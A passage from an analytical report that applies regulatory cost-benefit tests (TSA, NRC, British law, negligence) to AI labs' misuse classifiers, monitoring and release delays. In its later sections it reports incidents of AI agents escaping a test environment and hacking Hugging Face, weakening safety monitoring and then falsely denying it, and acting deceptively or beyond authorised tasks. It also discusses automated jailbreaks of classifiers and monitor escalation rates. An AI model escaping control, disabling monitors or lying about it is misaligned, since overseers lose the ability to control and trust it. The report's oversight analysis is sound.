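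TSA's cost estimate also changed, falling by 31% between the proposal and the final rule, mostly because the agency recalculated how much staff time the machines take. Passenger delay accounts for only $2.6 million of the annual total. TSA put no dollar value on lost privacy, one of the public's main objections, and the rule's accounting statement gives "N/A" for unquantified costs. A lab could similarly understate a filter's cost by counting its own computing and leaving out what refused users lose.

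Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) argued in a comment on the proposed rule that the scanners reduce risk far too little to justify their cost. The Mercatus Center objected that TSA wrote its analysis to justify a choice it had already made. The dates support this objection, since TSA began installing scanners in 2008 and consulted the public only after a court ordered it to in 2011. The D.C. Circuit rejected a later legal challenge in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. United States Department of Homeland Security*.

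A break-even figure can lead an agency to reject a measure only if the agency is willing to call some figures implausible. TSA calculated that its scanners would break even if they prevented one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, but it didn't estimate how often they do prevent attacks, so almost any result would have been compatible with keeping them. Before running the same calculation, a lab should write down how much harm it thinks the safeguard could prevent.

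### Cockpit doors and air marshals

Stewart and Mueller (2008), in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, asked a more useful question, because they compared two measures against the same threat. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required airlines to strengthen cockpit doors and put many more armed marshals on flights. Both measures are meant to stop hijackers from flying another airliner into a building. The comparison uses this formula:

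cost per life saved = annual cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × deaths per year without the measure)

| | Cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of the risk removed | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Expected lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

Stewart and Mueller used a limit of $1 million to $10 million per life, so the doors pass easily and the marshals fail badly.

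The costs are estimates from public figures, but the other inputs are assumptions. Stewart and Mueller assumed that without new security, an attack like the one in 2001 would happen every ten years, which gives 300 deaths a year. They also assumed that better intelligence and airport screening remove half of this risk, and split the other half equally among cockpit doors, air marshals, and resistance by crew and passengers. They cut the marshals' share by 90% because marshals were on at most about one flight in ten.

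The ranking is much more reliable than the two estimates of cost per life saved. If the true number of deaths were 3 a year instead of 300, the doors would cost $80 million per life saved and would also fail the cost-benefit test. But they would still save 225 times as many lives per dollar as the marshals, because changing the number of deaths changes both estimates by the same factor. With 300 deaths a year, the marshals would cost $30 million per life saved even if they were the only thing that worked against hijackers.

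The calculation counts only deaths, which is a serious omission for an attack on a city. But even if each attack also did $100 billion of damage (an illustrative figure), removing 1.67% of the risk would be worth about $217 million a year at $10 million per life, less than the $900 million the marshals cost. In later work summarised by the Mershon Center, Stewart and Mueller estimate that the marshals reduce risk by only 0.2%, for more than $1 billion a year.

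A lab that has no idea how likely a biological attack is can use the same approach to compare a classifier with closer vetting of users, because it needs to know only how much of the risk each removes and what each costs. However, the share of the risk that a measure removes depends on the other safeguards in place. In the aviation case, if airport screening removed 80% of the risk instead of half, the doors' share would fall from 16.67% to 6.67%, and their cost per life saved would rise to $2 million.

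### Filtered vents after Fukushima

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced a harder case after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, where operators struggled to release steam from overheating reactors. Thirty-one American reactors had similar containment buildings. A vent can keep such a building from bursting, but if the fuel has already melted, the vented steam carries radioactive material. A filter on the vent would trap most of that material.

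The NRC's backfit rule governs new requirements for existing reactors. According to the NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, a change must substantially increase the protection of the public, and the increase must justify the cost. However, if a reactor needs the change to give the public "adequate protection", the NRC must require it without considering cost. The staff did not use this exception for filters because evacuation would keep the health risk low.

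The next table gives the staff's estimates for one plant, from NRC slides. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| | Stronger vent, no filter | Stronger vent with filter | Added by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.0 million | $16.1 million | $14.1 million |
| Benefit at the expected accident rate | $0.9 million | $1.6 million | $0.7 million |
| Benefit if accidents are ten times as likely | $9.4 million | $16.5 million | $7.1 million |

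The staff recommended the filtered vent even though its costs were about ten times its benefits at the expected accident rate of one core meltdown per 50,000 years of reactor operation. For the filter alone, the costs were about twenty times the benefits.

The staff's main argument was defence in depth, the principle that safety should not depend on any single barrier. These reactors have many ways to keep the core cool, so meltdowns should be rare. But an earlier study of one such plant had found that the containment would fail in roughly three out of four meltdowns. A filter would work whatever had gone wrong earlier, and it would make operators more willing to open the vent in time. The staff also noted that most other countries had reached the same conclusion. Of 44 boiling-water reactors abroad, 38 had filters or planned to install them. Finally, Fukushima had cast doubt on estimates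 of how rare meltdowns are, and if they were ten times as likely, the benefits of a filtered vent would just cover its cost.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because it compares the filtered vent with doing nothing. A stronger vent without a filter would provide more than half of the benefit for an eighth of the cost. Adding the filter would bring another $7.1 million of benefit for another $14.1 million, even in the pessimistic case. Meltdowns would have to be about 20 times as likely as expected for the filter to break even. Power Magazine reported that others put the cost of the equipment at $30 million, which would double the gap.

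In March 2013 the commissioners ordered the stronger vents without filters and told the staff to study filtering further. By 2015 the staff had changed their minds, for reasons given in NRC's *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (2015). A more detailed model had produced a lower estimate of the meltdown rate, and pumping in water from outside would protect the containment in many accidents, with or without a filter. The risk of fatal cancer was also already less than a tenth of the NRC's safety goal, so no further reduction could count as substantial. In August 2015 the commissioners ended the work on a filter rule (Kearney, 2017, *Hardened Vents and Filtration*). They had also told the staff to ask for guidance on how to use arguments that can't be quantified, according to an NRC meeting transcript.

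AI labs use the same defence-in-depth argument when they add a classifier to a model that already refuses dangerous requests. The argument is good when nobody knows how often the first layer fails, but labs could use it to justify any number of layers unless someone states how wrong the estimates would have to be for the next one to be worthwhile. Engineers can dispute the claim that a filter is worthwhile if meltdowns are 20 times as likely as estimated, whereas the claim that it improves defence in depth is true however much the filter costs. The case also shows why a lab should look for a cheaper measure that provides most of the benefit, as the water pumps did.

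### Gross disproportion in British law

British law starts from the opposite presumption, that an employer should take a precaution unless it can show that the cost is far too high. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The meaning of that phrase comes largely from the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board*.

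Edwards, a miner, died when part of an underground roadway collapsed on him. The Coal Board argued that it could not be expected to shore up every roadway in every mine. Lord Justice Asquith replied that an employer has to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The employer is excused only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The board lost because it had not shown this for the roadway where Edwards died, but it did not have to shore up every roadway regardless of danger.

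No statute defines how far a safety measure's cost must exceed its benefit to be grossly disproportionate. HSE, the safety regulator, has no fixed formula, but its nuclear inspectors have used a starting point for risks to workers that allows costs of up to three times the benefits. For risks to the public, the multiple is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high. HSE's guidance applies this to an imaginary chemical plant where an explosion could kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 each year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Eliminating this risk is worth about £9,300, but because so many people could die at once, HSE suggests that the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

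The multiple can more than offset Britain's low value of a statistical life. At $2.9 million per life and a multiple of ten, a company may have to spend $29 million to avert one expected death, about twice the US health department's $14.1 million. At a multiple of two, it may have to spend $5.8 million, well below the US figure.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) also sorts risks into three bands. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and HSE doesn't usually press for further reductions. Risks in between are tolerable if the employer has reduced them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

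These bands can mislead when a risk is spread across the whole world, as in a pandemic. In Righetti's scenario with AI coaching, lone attackers cause about 14,000 expected deaths a year worldwide. If 30% of that risk came through one lab's model (an illustrative share), the model would account for about 4,200 expected deaths a year. Spread across 8 billion people, that is a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.9 million for each person, which falls in the "broadly acceptable" band.

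HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once, which treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. Righetti puts the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 10,000 people at 1% in the same scenario. The lab's 30% share of that risk would be about 1 in 330, or 15 times the limit. HSE designed the criterion for accidents at a single site, not for crimes people commit with a product, so it doesn't bind a lab. Still, the British approach suggests that a lab shouldn't judge catastrophic risk only by the danger to each individual.

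### Negligence and the suit against OpenAI

Courts usually consider a precaution after someone has been hurt. The best-known American test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was careless if the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss:

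*B* < *P* × *L*

Strictly, *P* should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. The test is then the net-benefit rule, applied by one judge to one precaution. The court held the barge's owner partly responsible because barges in the crowded wartime harbour often came loose and keeping someone aboard during working hours would have cost little.

In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July incident in which the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The heading of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, and the complaint doesn't rest on negligence. The state argues that OpenAI endangered the public and misled it about the company's safeguards. *California sues OpenAI,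 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

Much of the complaint would nevertheless fit a negligence case. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous and tested them in an environment with known kinds of weakness. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court accepts this, *P* was far from negligible. Suppose, for illustration, that better monitoring of tests would have cost $5 million a year and that a break-in does $100 million of harm. The monitoring would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of a break-in by more than 5 percentage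 points, which is plausible if OpenAI had already lost control of agents repeatedly.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. It also says it has strengthened its safeguards since July and published detailed reports. Pointing to other labs would be a weak defence to a negligence claim. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive forecasts. Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A lab therefore can't safely assume that a classifier is optional just because its competitors don't have one.

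PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a suit with ten counts, including negligence and strict liability. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages even if it took every reasonable precaution, so it has an incentive to compare a safeguard's cost with all the harm the safeguard would prevent.

The threat of a lawsuit gives labs much too little reason to prevent the worst disasters. If a pandemic did $10 trillion of damage and the responsible lab was worth $500 billion (an illustrative value), the lab could pay at most 5% of the loss. Victims would also have to prove that the harm would not have happened without the model, and a court might blame the attacker instead. Negligence law probably gives labs a better incentive to prevent moderate harms with a clear cause, such as a break-in by the lab's own agent.

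### What AI law requires

None of the main AI laws tells a lab to compare costs and benefits in this way, or to install a particular classifier.

The European Union comes closest to regulating which safeguards AI companies deploy. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons and loss of control. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter must define in advance what level of risk they will accept, leave a margin for error, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. Their safeguards must withstand deliberate attack, and the code lists filtering inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard. This resembles HSE's upper limit more than a cost-benefit test,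 because companies can't justify an unacceptable risk by the cost of reducing it. However, each company proposes its own limit, and the code contains no equivalent of HSE's 1 in 10,000.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, choose safeguards, and check that the safeguards are adequate. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also follow their framework, report serious incidents to the state, and avoid false statements about the risks. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million. The cascade costs $313 million a year for the illustrative lab with $10 billion of inference spending. The maximum fine is less than two days of that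 cost, so it would not by itself persuade a lab to keep the cascade.

A developer can therefore break the law by failing to do what it said it would, even if the law never required the safeguard. Within weeks, in February 2026, Fortune reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had violated the act in this way with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputes. Holding developers to their promises makes those promises more credible, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

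New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would have applied a test close to negligence, except that the state could have acted before anyone was hurt. The final law instead follows California's approach of requiring published frameworks, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents.

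### The same classifier under each rule

The illustrative lab's cascade costs $313 million a year, including $183 million in time that users lose to wrong refusals. The table applies each rule to this cascade. The thresholds are based on a value of $10 million per life, except in the British row, which uses $2.9 million.

| Rule | What the lab would have to establish | Threshold for the cascade |
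|---|---|---|
| Circular A-4 | Its net benefit is positive and larger than that of any alternative | More than 31 expected deaths averted a year |
| Break-even analysis | It could plausibly prevent disasters often enough | One epidemic of 10,000 deaths every 320 years |
| Backfit rule | Protection is inadequate without it, or it adds substantial protection that justifies its cost | None if protection is inadequate, otherwise 31 deaths |
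| Gross disproportion | To leave it out, that its cost far exceeds its benefit | 11 deaths at a multiple of ten, 54 at a multiple of two |
| Negligence | After an attack, that leaving it out was reasonable | About 31 deaths, if the court values lives as regulators do |
| AI statutes | It has published a framework and followed it | None |

If the cascade averts hundreds of expected deaths a year, it is justified under every rule that weighs costs, provided no alternative does better. The rules give different results when the benefit is modest. If the cascade averts 20 expected deaths a year, an American regulator would reject it because the $200 million benefit is less than the $313 million cost, but a British inspector who applied a multiple of ten would require it. The British test might be stricter still, because *Edwards* refers to the employer's own sacrifice. If refused users' lost time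 didn't count, the cost would be $130 million, and the inspector would require the cascade if it averted only about 4.5 expected deaths a year.

Who bears the burden of proof can matter more than the threshold. Suppose the lab estimates that the cascade would avert anywhere from 2 to 2,000 deaths a year. Under Circular A-4, someone would have to prove that the benefits exceed the costs. With so wide a range they would probably fail, and the cascade could be left out. In Britain, the lab would have to keep the cascade unless it proved that the costs were grossly disproportionate to the benefits, which it probably couldn't do either. The British burden of proof seems fairer for a lab, which knows more about its model than anyone else.

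The presumption needs a limit, however, because a lab could never prove that a useless safeguard averts nothing. The NRC's requirement of a substantial improvement provides one. A lab should have to justify leaving out a safeguard only when there is test evidence that it stops attacks the existing safeguards miss. The cascade would easily meet that condition, but a second classifier that mostly caught the same attacks as the first would not, even at a small fraction of the price.

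## What labs disclose, and what their choices reveal

An outsider checking a lab's decision to deploy a classifier would need to know how many attacks it stops, how often it blocks harmless requests, how much computation and delay it adds, how much risk remains, and why the lab chose it over the alternatives. Anthropic has published something on each, though often for different models and in different units.

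### What the labs publish

The table compares Anthropic's disclosures with examples from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| | Anthropic | Examples from OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attack queries on the cascade with a probe | Google DeepMind's selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42% of disguised ones |
| False positives | The cascade flagged 0.05% of Sonnet 4.5 traffic | Google DeepMind's probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests; OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra may stop legitimate work |
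| Compute overhead | About 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic | Google DeepMind's probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model check |
| Delay | Names delay as a constraint on real-time classifiers | OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra may slow legitimate work |
| Residual risk | "Low" or "very low" for each catastrophe it assesses, with a probability range for one | OpenAI says its misalignment monitor doesn't replace a well-aligned model |
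| Reasons | Explains why it protected Opus 4 and why it gave offline monitoring less priority | OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate problems, with separate checks |

Even figures from the same lab can be hard to compare. Anthropic's 0.05% figure for Sonnet is per exchange, but its *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. If, for illustration, a session had 20 exchanges and each was equally likely to trigger the safeguards, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, or about five times the Sonnet figure. The share of exchanges could be higher still if the triggers cluster in the sessions of a few biologists.

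Some disclosures describe drawbacks that a refusal rate doesn't measure. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 says the model scores about as well as Opus 4.8 in areas where the classifiers trigger, and about as well as the less restricted Mythos 5 elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a newer classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It also says Anthropic moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on safeguards. This took staff time away from other work.

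Labs also publish cases of misuse they have caught. Only one of the cases Anthropic describes from December 2025 to August 2026 involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. Stronger safeguards may have deterred attackers from using these models, but the number may also be low because Fable was on sale for only about the last three months of that period, or because some misuse went unnoticed.

There is less public information about how labs monitor their own agents. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* found that, as far as its researchers knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything on monitoring these agents after the fact. That leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. GovAI recommends that labs report three shares, which together give the chance that staff notice an attack and act on it:

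chance of escalation = share of output monitored × share of attacks sent to a reviewer × share of those the reviewer escalates

With illustrative values of 50%, 90% and 80%, the chance is 36%, even though each value seems reasonable by itself. The last share is easy to overlook. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct alarms about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for longer. GovAI also wants labs to report how long detection takes, since an alert that arrives a week late may be useless.

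### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", along with access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties and a search for jailbreaks in circulation.

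The promise sets a minimum for robustness but no maximum for false positives, so a filter that blocked all of biology would satisfy it. The minimum is also ambiguous because attackers improve, and a classifier that was hard to beat in 2025 may be easy to beat now. A new classifier could match the old one against today's attackers and still stop fewer attacks than the old one did when it was new. The fairest test would be to have the same people attack both versions.

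Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists its public safety goals, says the company can maintain the rigour of its protections but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers. That is reasonable, because nobody knows what attackers will try next. It also means customers and regulators can more easily hold Anthropic to having a classifier than to stopping attacks with it.

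The roadmap's October 2026 update shows how quickly attacks can improve. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biological classifiers and compared it with people in its bug bounty programme, using the same eight questions on three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

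Anthropic counts this as a completed goal, since it can now find weaknesses faster and fix them. But it also makes earlier evidence of robustness less reassuring. If an attacker built a similar system, the hours human testers needed to find a jailbreak would be a poor guide to how long the classifier would hold. An attacker would probably be slower than Anthropic, which has advantages such as knowledge of the classifiers and freedom from account bans.

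### The risk-benefit determination

Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the safeguards in place and how well they work, estimate the risk that remains, and explain whether the benefits justify it (a "risk-benefit determination"). If Anthropic later departs from the practices it has described, it must track and report noteworthy changes. Readers can therefore use the reports as a record of decisions and compare what the company planned with what it did.

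The February 2026 determination covers the company as a whole. Anthropic rates the risks as low and concludes that its development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things. The benefits it discusses include especially useful applications of AI, making safer practices feasible for the industry, and informing the world about the technology.

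A company could pass this test while running a classifier that isn't worthwhile or lacking one that would be. To judge a single safeguard, Anthropic would have to compare the risks and benefits with and without it. The argument would also justify almost any level of risk if the benefits of having a safety-minded company at the frontier were large enough, and those benefits are very hard to measure.

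The determination also concentrates on catastrophic risks from biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. thezvi finds it odd that the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threat models. Anthropic may be right that most cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough to include, but its cyber classifiers interrupt a great deal of legitimate work. As a result, its main weighing of risks and benefits does not cover one of its more disruptive groups of safeguards.

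### When rivals pose the same risk

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with two lists, one of measures it plans to take whatever other companies do and one of more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful lab paused alone, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace.

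The change makes the difference between absolute and marginal risk important. Suppose, with invented figures, that misuse of leading labs' models causes 1,000 expected deaths a year, and that withdrawing one lab's model would lower this only to 990 because most attackers would switch to another. The absolute risk is 1,000 deaths a year, but the lab's marginal risk is 10. The lab could call its model safe enough based on its marginal risk even though the industry as a whole was doing great harm.

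Anthropic's policy allows arguments based on marginal risk but adds conditions. If the company judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what good its continued work would do, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a Risk Report. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

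The extra approval is a useful check because it takes the decision away from the two people who would normally make it. Its weakness is that the extra analysis is required only if Anthropic first concludes that the absolute risk is high. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from non-novel biological and chemical weapons as very low even if every developer had similar models and practices, so it didn't need a marginal argument for that threat. If Anthropic underestimated the absolute risk, it could avoid the conditions altogether.

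Marginal risk is still the right way to value a single filter, but if every lab relied on it, each could use the others as an excuse. Anthropic tries to address this by tying some of its commitments to what competitors do. For example, if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection and delay its own models until it can.

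Under another of these commitments, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. For this to work, labs have to know what each other's safeguards cost. Anthropic's published overhead of about 1% makes it harder for a competitor to claim that good classifiers are unaffordable.

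### Protecting Opus 4 without proof of danger

Anthropic's choices give some evidence of how it applies these principles. In May 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 a stronger set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which includes real-time classifiers. The model's measured uplift was 2.53, below the threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic acted because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

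The uncertainty in the trial helps to explain this. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 13 percentage points for the score of participants with Opus 4. At the top of that range the uplift would be 3.04, which is above the threshold. Participants with the weaker Sonnet 4 scored 42%, plus or minus 11 points, so the top of its range was only 2.12. Anthropic left Sonnet 4 with the weaker ASL-2 protections. (These ranges ignore the uncertainty in the internet-only group's score.)

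In addition to the trial, biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned Opus 4 for three days. They found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, but it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Protecting a model before its danger is certain can make sense because the two possible mistakes have different costs. If *q* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* is the value of the harm the safeguard would avert if it is, and *C* is the safeguard's cost, protection is worthwhile when:

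*q* × *H* > *C*

If a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would avert harm worth $1 billion, a 10% chance of danger is enough to justify deploying it. A lab that waits for a trial to prove the danger is requiring a much higher probability, and people might die while researchers run the trial.

Anthropic made a different choice for Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model that still had only ASL-2 protections in February 2026. On one virology test with an ASL-3 threshold of 0.8, Haiku scored 0.76, while Sonnet 4.5, which has ASL-3 protections, scored 0.89. Anthropic trains ASL-2 models to refuse dangerous requests, but it does not list real-time classifiers among their protections.

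A score of 0.76 is too close to 0.8 to be very reassuring, though Anthropic also considers other tests. The company attributes the difference to Haiku's limited capabilities. Computational overhead may also have mattered, because the same classifier adds a larger percentage to a small model's computation.

In August 2026, thezvi predicted that labs would treat their thresholds loosely in both directions. They would add safeguards to a model that seemed dangerous even if it passed the tests, as happened with Opus 4, and they would find a reason to ignore a threshold if the model that crossed it seemed harmless. This flexibility is useful when tests are crude, but it also makes a lab's decision impossible for outsiders to predict from a score and a threshold.

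### Giving up on offline monitoring, then expanding it

Anthropic's May 2025 plan for ASL-3 included offline monitoring, or review after the model has answered. The company expected this to reveal which jailbreaks people were using. It also noted that an offline classifier can outperform a real-time one because it can take more time and use more computation.

By February 2026, Anthropic had "de-emphasized this measure" because it was not "actionable enough to prioritize". This one-sentence explanation omits the number of flags, the amount of misuse found and the staff time spent, so outsiders can't judge the decision. Reviewers may have been reading mostly false alarms, but even a monitor that finds no misuse provides evidence about how common misuse is.

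Anthropic gave a better reason for dropping a different check, which reviewed a sample of its training data for conflicts with the principles it wants Claude to follow. According to Anthropic, the check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later run again found nothing. These results are direct evidence that the check was redundant. For offline monitoring, the equivalent evidence would be a comparison showing that other safeguards had already caught everything it flagged.

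Anthropic's later decisions suggest it at least partly changed its mind. In June 2026 it launched the self-assessment monitor, which ranks its flags for review. In August, after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems, Anthropic said it had expanded offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

These decisions are consistent if the usefulness of a flag changed between them. Reviewers often can't find out whether a stranger's biology question is legitimate. When a flag concerns an internal agent, staff can inspect the agent's task, stop the agent and repair its environment. But the incidents also made the danger more obvious, so Anthropic may instead have been slow to see the value of monitoring. Its reviews of external cyber evaluations had generally covered only a sample of transcripts.

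### Holding back new models

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced two delays. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The other delay directly concerns inference-time safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

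Anthropic had made nearly the opposite choice in June, when it launched Fable 5 with a crude filter that blocked almost all biology. Such a filter doesn't have to tell dangerous questions from harmless ones, but it blocks many harmless ones as a result. It does less to stop attackers who can disguise a question's subject. Blocking more subjects would therefore not have been enough in November if the main weakness was robustness, which the results of October's automated attacks make plausible. Another possible reason for the later choice is that a broad filter would have made a more capable model too frustrating to use.

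Amodei calls the delays "costly", and a rough calculation supports that. Suppose a new model would add $130 million a week to sales, the illustrative figure used earlier, and the pause lasts ten weeks. The company would forgo $1.3 billion in sales, or about $585 million after subtracting the computing costs it would avoid. If each life is valued at $10 million, better classifiers would have to avert about 58 expected deaths to justify the delay. The cost would be lower if customers only bought later, and higher if they moved to a competitor for good.

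### OpenAI's decisions

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, too, had held back a model, shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

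OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with tighter monitoring instead. Its decision not to do so suggests it sees limits to what inference-time safeguards can make up for. But OpenAI also had other reasons for caution, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

OpenAI's disclosures about monitoring are useful because they include failures. ABC News reported in October that the company had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. A detection rate measured with the monitor running would overstate protection if the agent could weaken the monitor. A lab should therefore report both how well its monitors work and how often they are running.

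Both companies have also disclosed pauses in training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes Anthropic as the second of the leading labs to reveal that it had paused some advanced training because of unauthorised attacks by agents. Such a pause is stronger evidence of concern than a new policy document, because the company loses time it could have spent improving its products.

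### What a safeguard's cost implies

Economists often infer how much people value something from what they give up for it. In principle, the same method could show how much a lab values averted risk. Let Δ*H* be the expected deaths a safeguard averts each year, *V* the value the lab places on averting one death, *C* the safeguard's cost to the lab, and *R* everything else the lab gains from it. If the lab chooses rationally, it deploys the safeguard only when:

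*V* × Δ*H* + *R* ≥ *C*

If *R* is zero, the lab values the harm averted at no less than the cost. For the illustrative lab, the computing bill puts that value at $100 million a year or more with the cascade, and $2.37 billion a year or more with the first Constitutional Classifiers. Switching to the cheaper cascade would not mean the lab valued safety less, because it would still be willing to pay more if it had to.

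Even this simple version can't separate *V* from Δ*H*. A lab that spends $100 million might value each death averted at $10 million and expect to avert ten, or value each at $1 million and expect to avert a hundred. Heavy spending may therefore reflect a lot of concern for strangers or just a high estimate of the risk.

*R* is the larger problem because it could easily exceed the cost. A classifier may allow a lab to release a model it would otherwise have to withhold. On the same illustrative assumptions, releasing a model one week sooner brings in about $59 million after computing costs, which lowers the implied value of averted harm from $100 million to $41 million. If the model comes out two weeks sooner, the classifier covers its own cost, and even a lab that placed no value on strangers' lives might deploy it.

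Government pressure adds to *R*. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if Fable's safeguards were easy to jailbreak, the model could pose national security risks large enough to prompt government intervention. The week before Fable's release, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Anthropic added a stricter classifier when it redeployed Fable, and that choice may therefore show how much the company valued being allowed to sell the model. The threat of lawsuits adds to *R* in the same way.

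Reputation may be worth more than any of these. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the November delay. A 7% rise adds $7 billion for each $100 billion of a company's market value, far more than the $780 million in sales that a six-week delay would cost on the illustrative figures. The rise is weak evidence that investors like safety, because Amodei also called for rules that would bind competitors, and there were rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But it does show that a choice that looks costly need not hurt shareholders.

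The safeguards a lab rejects could in principle put an upper limit on how much it values averting a harm. If the lab turned down a safeguard that would cost $50 million and bring no other benefit, it presumably valued the harm averted at less than $50 million. This method is hard to apply because labs seldom announce what they have rejected. Anthropic's decision on offline monitoring can't provide a limit unless we know what the monitoring cost.

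Choices between two safeguards are more informative, because both may help the lab's reputation about equally. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed an experimental security project so that the same staff could make many smaller improvements to its defences, which it said would bring greater safety benefits. Anthropic thus ranked the two options by safety benefit without putting a dollar value on either. A lab would reveal more about its priorities by publishing more such comparisons than by publishing its total safety budget.

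### Confidentiality and independent review

Labs have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. An attacker who knew which phrases a classifier missed, or how long engineers took to fix a jailbreak, could use that knowledge to plan an attack. Anthropic says it redacts its roadmap partly to avoid giving "threat actors" too much information about its current protections, and partly to protect intellectual property. Its policy also allows redactions for legal reasons and for privacy. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic removed a whole section on its safeguards against biological misuse. It also removed the description of one of eight ways an attacker might get around those safeguards, and details of how it vets exempt users.

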